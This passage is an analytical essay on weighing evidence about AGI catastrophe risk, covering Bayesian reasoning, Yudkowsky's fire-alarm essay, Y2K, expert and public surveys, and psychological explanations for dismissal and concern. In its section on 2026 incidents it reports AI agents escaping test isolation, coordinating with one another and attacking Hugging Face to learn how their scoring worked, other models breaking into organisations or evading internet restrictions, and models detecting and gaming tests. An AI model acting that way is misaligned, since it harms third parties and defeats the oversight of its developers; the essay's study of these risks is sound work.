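Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is real, and that only future systems could cause a catastrophe. She might put the chance of seeing no catastrophe so far at 98 per cent if the risk is real and 100 per cent if it isn't. (All these figures are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the risk would be real in 200, and 196 of those would have had no catastrophe yet, along with all of the other 800. Our world is one of those 996, and the risk is real in 196 of them, so her estimate should fall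 only slightly, from 20 per cent to 19.7 per cent.

Now suppose she thinks a real risk would have a 70 per cent chance of producing early incidents, such as AI systems breaking out of tests. She puts the chance of such incidents at 20 per cent even without a risk of catastrophe, because all software goes wrong sometimes. Of the 200 dangerous worlds, 140 have incidents and 60 don't. Of the 800 other worlds, 160 have incidents and 640 don't. If she sees no incidents, she is in one of 700 worlds, of which 60 are dangerous, so her belief falls to 8.6 per cent. If she sees some, she is in one of 300 worlds, of which 140 are dangerous, so her belief rises to 47 per cent.

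The sceptic's argument is therefore very weak on the first set of assumptions and fairly good on the second. The second set also limits what worried people can claim. Before she looks, our believer has a 70 per cent chance of ending up at 8.6 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of ending up at 47 per cent, which averages out at the 20 per cent she started with. If the average were different, she would already know which way her estimate was likely to move, and she should have changed it in advance. Someone who considers quiet years uninformative, because incidents are about as likely whether or not the risk is real, can't then treat an incident as strong evidence.

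Someone can consistently ignore the absence of incidents and still be alarmed by one only if she thinks incidents are very rare whether or not the risk is real. Suppose she starts with a 20 per cent belief that the risk is real, and puts the probability of an incident at 2 per cent if it is and 0.1 per cent if it isn't. Her belief falls to 19.7 per cent if she sees no incident and rises to 83 per cent if she sees one. But she must then have been almost certain beforehand that she would never see one. Anyone who argued that misaligned systems would soon start evading their restrictions did expect incidents, and so has to count years without them as evidence for the sceptic's view.

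### Smoke without an alarm

People can also stay calm when danger is visible. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Each person looks to see whether the others are worried, sees calm faces, and tries to look calm too.

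Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. People still leave when it rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish about leaving. He predicts that AGI will have no equivalent. There may be warning signs, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, we learned mostly that a machine can play chess without general intelligence. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, seemed to him to use more general methods, but anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought.

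Yudkowsky argues against waiting until AGI is clearly close before working on its dangers. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If people leading a field can be so wrong, others can't learn much from their own sense that a problem looks hard.

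He once tested this at a conference, where most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and another named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading on which the best systems then scored between 50 and 60 per cent. Within months a new method had reached about 70 per cent, still below the forecast limit but probably much closer to it than the forecaster had expected.

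A reader's comment under the essay compares breakthroughs to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the one that produces the 1, the roller should expect to need twenty more. If breakthroughs arrive like this, forecasters can reason well and still get no warning.

However, Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, and he accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. His argument shows that calm among experts is weak evidence that AGI is distant, but it gives us no reason to think that AGI is near. Weak evidence should still count, and another reader, who thought AGI was further away than he did, made this point about his suggestion that a secret laboratory might already have it. She agreed that this was possible, but thought that seeing no sign of such a laboratory should count a little against it.

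His prediction that there will never be an alarm also looks too strong. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction wanted to make it easier to voice concern about AI, which is roughly what an alarm does. They made the worry respectable, and Mother Jones reports that by November 2026 some observers who had doubted the arguments had partly changed their minds. But there was still nothing close to the general agreement that a fire alarm produces.

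### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues doubt that we can count on getting proof early enough for waiting to be a sensible policy, because AI's abilities change quickly while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Their own report, for example, came out in February 2026 but covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include any incidents from 2026.

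The report concludes that current systems lack the abilities to cause a loss of control, although they are improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. If that is right, nobody should have expected such a catastrophe by the time the report appeared, whether or not the risk is real. Its absence therefore barely changes the estimate of the risk, as in the first of the two calculations above.

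Researchers have solid data on harm from AI-generated media and on AI's ability to find weaknesses in software, but for risks that depend on future abilities they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Tests before release may not fill this gap, because AI models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. AI companies also have reasons to withhold what they know. After METR published its redacted report on Anthropic, a sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that it "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and fears that AI could soon overpower humanity, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

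The dilemma is not an argument for acting early, because acting too soon also has drawbacks. The same reasoning would apply to any imaginary danger that is hard to study, so it should persuade only people who already have some reason to think the danger is plausible.

A partial solution is to decide in advance what evidence would trigger what response. For example, a company might commit to adding particular safeguards if a model passes a particular test of dangerous ability. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, though most such efforts are voluntary. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggested that we might similarly pick a more or less arbitrary advance in AI as the signal and train people to respond to it.

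### The preparedness paradox and the millennium bug

The absence of disasters is also hard to interpret when people have taken precautions. If the precautions work, nothing happens, so they look unnecessary, which is known as the preparedness paradox. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial that The Korea Times carried in autumn 2026, mentions that OpenAI had just withheld its latest model because of safety concerns. If releasing that model would have done serious damage, we will never see the damage. But someone selling useless precautions can also point to a lack of disasters, so the paradox can't show that any particular precaution was worthwhile.

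The best-known dispute of this kind is about the millennium bug, or Y2K. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s many people feared that payrolls, lifts and air navigation would fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparing at around US$300 billion, and John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, cites an estimate of as much as US$500 billion. In the first hour after midnight, the most serious failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

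In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States had been necessary. Quiggin, an Australian economist, thinks organisations wasted most of the money. The lack of a disaster can't settle this, because both sides would have predicted it. Countries that did little provide more useful evidence. Italy's official Y2K body met for the first time in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, yet computers there kept working too.

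The Senate committee admitted that this was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that poorly prepared countries had made many repairs in the last two months, that multinational companies had helped them, and that many organisations had temporarily turned their computers' clocks back. It also warned that companies and governments had no incentive to report failures. On the website of the official international centre, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. These explanations probably account for part of the surprise, but it is hard to believe that they account for all of it. Both sides had reputations to protect, since the senators had pressed for the effort and Quiggin was one of the few commentators who had publicly doubted it. The comparison between countries supports Quiggin's doubts about most of the spending, though he acknowledges that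 the work prevented some minor problems. His later retrospective, *Y2K*, also describes the different view of programmers in large organisations, who had fixed plenty of bugs and seen their efforts succeed completely.

The consultancy Gartner, which had done much to spread the alarm, estimated that 35 per cent of the failures would come during 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and the rest later in 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, some of them badly prepared, and nobody reported the failure of a critical system. Quiggin's most useful argument is that by then the best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero, and that most organisations could have waited and fixed problems as they arose. The theory had predicted early incidents, and people should have become less worried when none came.

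Fixing problems as they arise works for a payroll error that someone can correct the next morning. It would not work for an AI system that prevented people from correcting it, so the sceptics' success with Y2K is not a reason to dismiss the loss-of-control argument. Gartner's schedule is still a useful example of what a worried forecaster ought to provide. Quiggin also remarks that almost no serious peer-reviewed research supported the Y2K scare, whereas governments have been slow to act on a large body of research about climate change.

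### What would lower concern

The loss-of-control argument has consequences for systems that exist already or will exist soon, so we can check it without waiting for a catastrophe, just as engineers can inspect a dam in a dry year. Some critics object that if the lack of a catastrophe doesn't count against the danger, nothing could, and the claim is unfalsifiable. That would be a serious defect, but these checks could produce evidence against the claim.

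If more capable models proved steadily less likely to pursue goals nobody had given them, that would count against Carlsmith's premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones. Bloomberg's editors say newer models often outperform older ones on safety benchmarks. This should reassure us a little, but it would reassure us more if the models could not tell they were being tested. Concern should also fall if ordinary security measures ended the break-outs, or if progress levelled off well short of the abilities in premise 1. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau before 2030 plausible.

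Dated forecasts also help. Daniel Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and if the year ends without one, he and those who share his reasoning should lose some confidence in it. Paul Christiano's warning of a possible disaster within six months is harder to test, because a "reasonable chance" is compatible with nothing happening. If he meant 10 per cent, six months without a disaster would be only slightly less likely on his view than on a complete sceptic's. Sceptics who are confident that AI will remain controllable should also be able to answer a version of Yudkowsky's question: what are they sure AI systems will not do in the next two years?

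One study has already produced the kind of result that should lower concern about misuse, though not about loss of control. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teachers or written protocols. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

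The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. Other results showed some signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

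The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the preparedness paradox can't explain this result. The result also differed from the predictions of experts and experienced forecasters, who had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 per cent.

The trial is decent evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a modest one, because it was much more likely to detect a large effect. So few people succeeded in either group that, by the researchers' own calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought it equally likely that AI had no effect and that it doubled the odds should now give the doubling a probability of about 40 per cent, assuming that the trial had a 5 per cent chance of a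 false alarm. If the alternative was a tripling instead, its probability should fall from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to it never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

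### The incidents of 2026

The kind of early incident that some people expected has already occurred. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and METR judged that their main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

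Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches, and another incident involved a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe.

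Bloomberg's editors regard such cases as ordinary security failures. They say that follow-up analyses attributed the incidents more to flaws in oversight and engineering than to mysterious new abilities. In their view, companies can deal with these flaws through well-known measures, such as standard sandbox controls and continuous monitoring of the agents. Where AI systems have hacked into something, they have used traditional methods, only faster or with more sophistication. The editors conclude that the incidents "argue for prudence more than panic". They add, correctly, that there is no expert consensus that extinction is likely, but there is also none that it is unlikely.

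Others think the incidents are early warnings. They are most concerned that the agents in the Hugging Face incident put a good score ahead of their designers' wishes. A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company when nobody had asked them to. Both readings can be correct, because the editors are mostly explaining how the agents escaped and the worried observers are mostly explaining what they did next.

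The two sides disagree about how likely the incidents would be if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. In the example above, that chance was 20 per cent. A sceptic could reasonably say this is far too low, because companies were testing powerful hacking tools in a hurry and some were bound to get loose. If incidents were 90 per cent likely with a real risk and 60 per cent likely without one, seeing them would raise a 20 per cent belief in the risk to only about 27 per cent, rather than the earlier 47. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on how likely incidents would be without a real risk, which nobody knows.

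Applying Bayes' rule afresh to every new headline would also be a mistake. Treating four incidents as separate evidence, each with the original figures, would raise the same person's estimate from 20 to 97 per cent. But the incidents were not independent. Several happened during tests of similar abilities, in environments that companies had set up badly, so the first incident had already provided much of the evidence that the fourth could.

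The rate of incidents after companies fix their security is more informative. If the incidents were ordinary failures, they should become rare as controls improve. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some of its training. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs still got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. This is only weak evidence against the reassuring view, because a few weeks is little time to rebuild a company's security, and OpenAI did stop the run.

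People can also count only the incidents that come to light. The Senate committee noticed after Y2K that companies prefer to fix their failures quietly, and AI companies have the same incentive. Anthropic's faulty tests began in April, and the public heard about the breaches at the end of July. For part of that time, anyone who said that no AI system had ever broken into a real organisation on its own may well have been wrong and had no way to find out.

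## Who dismisses AGI risk, and what explains their view?

How worried AI experts appear depends a good deal on the question they are asked. In one survey of 111 experts, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

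### A survey of why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people to find out which beliefs lie behind worry and scepticism. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and estimates that about 10 per cent responded. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his project. About 66 per cent of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, which is much more demanding than matching people at most intellectual work.

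Field used the AI model Claude to extract sceptics' objections from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had held with AI experts, then turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
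| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
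| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect drives for self-preservation. They differed from the others far more over whether people could always turn off a badly behaved system. However, all nine of the safety researchers' averages match whole numbers divided by seven, so they probably come from just seven people.

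Field found that people who thought of future AIs as tools without goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off, and to want AGI sooner. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe, which he calls the "uncontrollable agent" view. He concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews, but the correlations don't show that they fall into two camps, because traits can be correlated and still vary smoothly, as height and arm length do.

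### Does ignorance explain scepticism?

Many of the experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 58 per cent had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The figure for the alignment problem was 33 per cent. Fifteen per cent of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

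The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's recruitment may have contributed to the correlation too. Safety researchers know these terms from their work, and most of those in the sample came through a fellowship for people who take the risk seriously. Adding a few such people to a survey would produce a correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

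Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half the experts expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them didn't know the term. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning than the others. If the correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity with such terms were enough to conclude that ignorance causes scepticism, we would also have to conclude that ignorance of engineering causes alarm.

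An experiment within the survey came closer to testing the explanation. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Participants liked Russell's text best.

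Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are robust. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and none spent long on it, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Some participants clearly understood their text and rejected it. One complained that if trends could predict the future, he would be rich from the stock market.

### Larger surveys of researchers

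AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance, up from 5 per cent in 2023, that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3 per cent, and about half of respondents gave a figure below 10 per cent.

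Researchers are divided over how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked them what pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. False information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that different wordings of the extinction question drew similar answers. The 2023 results, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, partly support her. Depending on the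 wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The difference is noticeable, but even 38 per cent is too large a share to suggest that respondents generally dismissed the risk.

Question wording has a much larger effect on predicted dates. Respondents to the latest survey gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. We shouldn't treat either date as a considered forecast, because the two outcomes sound almost the same but the answers are 56 years apart.

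A larger survey seems to contradict AI Impacts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control, which the team counted separately. Malicious use was the most common worry, at about 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. On another question, 87 per cent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

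The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked how likely the worst outcome was, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked what came first in people's minds. A homeowner may think there is a 5 per cent chance of a flood and still worry most about the mortgage. Together, the answers suggest that many researchers who don't give the risk priority would still put its probability well above zero.

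Both teams heard from only a small share of the people they invited (7.6 per cent for O'Donovan and colleagues), and people with strong opinions may be more likely to answer. When sceptics decline, as Dietterich did, the remaining sample is more worried. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Self-selection can have a large effect. In an extreme case, the audience at a public Harvard event on AI and existential risk put the risk at 50.5 per cent on average before the event, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 per cent.

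More recent polls are smaller. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI capable of improving itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found this very plausible, 33 per cent somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent not plausible at all. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk between 60 and 80 per cent, others called the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

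### The public

Outright dismissal is a minority view among the public too. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Taken literally, that makes the public far more pessimistic than AI researchers. But people face no consequences for what they tell a pollster, and in the same survey 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

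Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, a year later, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In Russia, 59 per cent of 1,800 people who answered an online poll in November 2026 thought fears of losing control of AI were justified, and 31 per cent thought they were exaggerated. Young Russians were more dismissive. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 41 per cent of those under 30 thought the fears were exaggerated, compared with 24 per cent of those over 60.

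### When sceptics and worried experts talk

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, arranged long conversations among 22 people who disagreed about existential risk from AI. Such conversations should help if sceptics have merely missed the arguments. One group consisted of AI experts who were concerned about the risk. The sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

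After eight weeks, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The two groups then looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

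Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. Their forecasts were also much closer when the question was broader. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned participants 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slower and people to adapt, and they wanted stronger evidence before accepting such an unusual claim. The concerned group gave more weight to the argument that people would struggle to control something more capable than themselves.

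A group of 22 people is too small to generalise from, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. Still, the result is hard to explain by ignorance. It fits Fisher and Severini's argument in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disagreements about AI's future depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history and how technologies develop. If they are right, teaching sceptics how language models work or showing worried people more benchmarks will probably not change their minds.

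### Psychological explanations for dismissal

People who worry about AGI often attribute scepticism to exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to estimate later values. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the tenth is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to participants did not improve their estimates.

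The bias can affect what people want governments to do. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020, each with more than 500 participants, while coronavirus infections were growing exponentially. Participants tended to think of the growth as linear. If 1,000 cases double every three days, there are 32,000 after 15 days, but someone who expects another 1,000 every three days predicts only 6,000. Participants who were warned about this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and showed more support for social distancing.

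These experiments were not about AI, but there is some evidence that the public expects slower AI progress than specialists do. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Exponential growth bias could explain this pattern, but so could the public's paying less attention to AI news.

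The pattern also fits badly with the idea that the bias explains dismissal. The public gave the slowest forecast, yet most Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Superforecasters gave the fastest, although most of the sceptics in 2023 were superforecasters. They were not necessarily the same individuals, and some may have changed their minds since, but people can expect rapid progress and still think the danger is small. At most, the bias could explain why some people think AGI is far off, but not why others expect it soon and trust us to control it.

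Another explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated deaths from quieter ones such as diabetes. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so the risk may seem smaller than it is, although people can remember films about one. In *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, an imaginary podcast host remains sceptical because he can't picture the disaster. A commenter could picture it and found the arguments fairly convincing, but the image was so obviously fictional that it made the conclusion sound silly.

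A related theory, psychological distance, holds that we think more abstractly about events that are far away, distant in time, uncertain or likely to happen to other people, and may therefore feel less need to act. AGI risk seems distant in several of these ways. However, the theory was developed for other subjects, and the surveys described above did not measure how distant AI catastrophe felt to people. The incidents of 2026 made the danger seem closer, so they would offer a natural test of the theory.

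The same post describes two plausible but invented characters, a manager who needs AI to succeed so he can buy his wife her dream house and a scientist who copes with anxiety by denying its cause. Field's survey provides a rough check on whether professional interest explains dismissal. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (averages of 3.57 and 3.27), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance among so few people. People in industry also agreed least that safety work wastes time. A financial motive is an even less likely explanation for the superforecasters' views, since most of them did not make their living from AI.

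### Psychological explanations for concern

Sceptics can give equally plausible explanations for why other people worry, and one is a selection effect in who writes about the risk. Suppose 1,000 clever people examine the case for AGI risk, and 50 find it convincing. Forty of those 50 start writing about it, because they think the future depends on it. Of the 950 who were not convinced, only 10 explain why. A newcomer will then find four essays in favour for every one against, even though 95 per cent of the people who examined the case rejected it. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs in any field that people join because they believe it is important. It also means that people spend years refining the arguments for concern, while many of the replies are never revised.

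This kind of selection, greater knowledge, or both could explain why the safety researchers in Field's survey were so worried. The survey can't separate these explanations. The same problem applies to the observation that people who have thought longest about AGI risk tend to be the most concerned, since people who find a subject unimportant usually stop thinking about it.

Group pressure may strengthen the effect. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors in about a third of cases. Such pressure is usually used to explain why people stay calm about AI. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes a young researcher who skips her slides on existential risk because two confident speakers have just reassured the audience. The same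 pressure could lead her to skip optimistic slides in an office or a group of friends where everyone expects catastrophe. AI safety is a small community with close social ties, so a few influential members could shift many estimates at once, and a newcomer might mistake those estimates for independent opinions. Safety researchers also have a professional interest in other people taking the risk seriously, because their funding and status depend on it.

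People are also drawn to dramatic stories. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break after an invasion is only one way relations could end. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* could have the same effect. Each extra detail, such as the factories on the icecaps, makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. This should make readers cautious about the scenario, but a general argument such as Carlsmith's doesn't depend on any particular story being right.

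At least one large study has tested beliefs about AI itself. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about it. Some readers may have learned of a real danger from the headlines. But if a few lines of text can raise concern, part of the public's worry in autumn 2026 probably reflects how often AI was in the news.

Temperament may matter too. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to disposition, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". It is refreshing that he explains his own side's view this way, but one man's remark about himself is little evidence about everyone else.

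### Why a cause does not refute a view

A person can have a bias or a financial interest and still be right, like the software engineer with savings in AI shares. We can't learn a room's temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, but the room may well be at 20 degrees. By Bayes' rule, if someone would hold the same opinion whether or not the risk was real, her opinion should not move our estimate in either direction.

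This helps us decide how much weight to give a survey. If we learned that most researchers had copied their estimates from colleagues, a median of 10 per cent would be much weaker evidence than if all 1,580 had judged independently. It would still be a mistake to replace the median with zero or 50 per cent.

A suspected bias is most helpful when it points to a specific mistake we can check. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away can work out where five more years of progress at today's rate would lead. If the answer shocks her into changing her mind, the bias was probably part of the reason for her view. If she replies that the growth will level off long before then, she has given a reason that we need evidence about AI to judge.

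## How do capability trends become an argument for concern?

Many people who worry about AGI base their concern more on extrapolating today's rate of progress a few years ahead than on stories about runaway machines. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes an online critic called Mouthy Infidel, who wrote that several measures of AI capability have grown exponentially and that extrapolating them "suggests very short timelines", meaning that AGI will come soon.

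The full argument has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of what AI systems can do.
2. Fit a line to past results.
3. Extend the line into the future.
4. Name a level on the measure that would matter.
5. Start preparing early enough to be ready when AI reaches that level.

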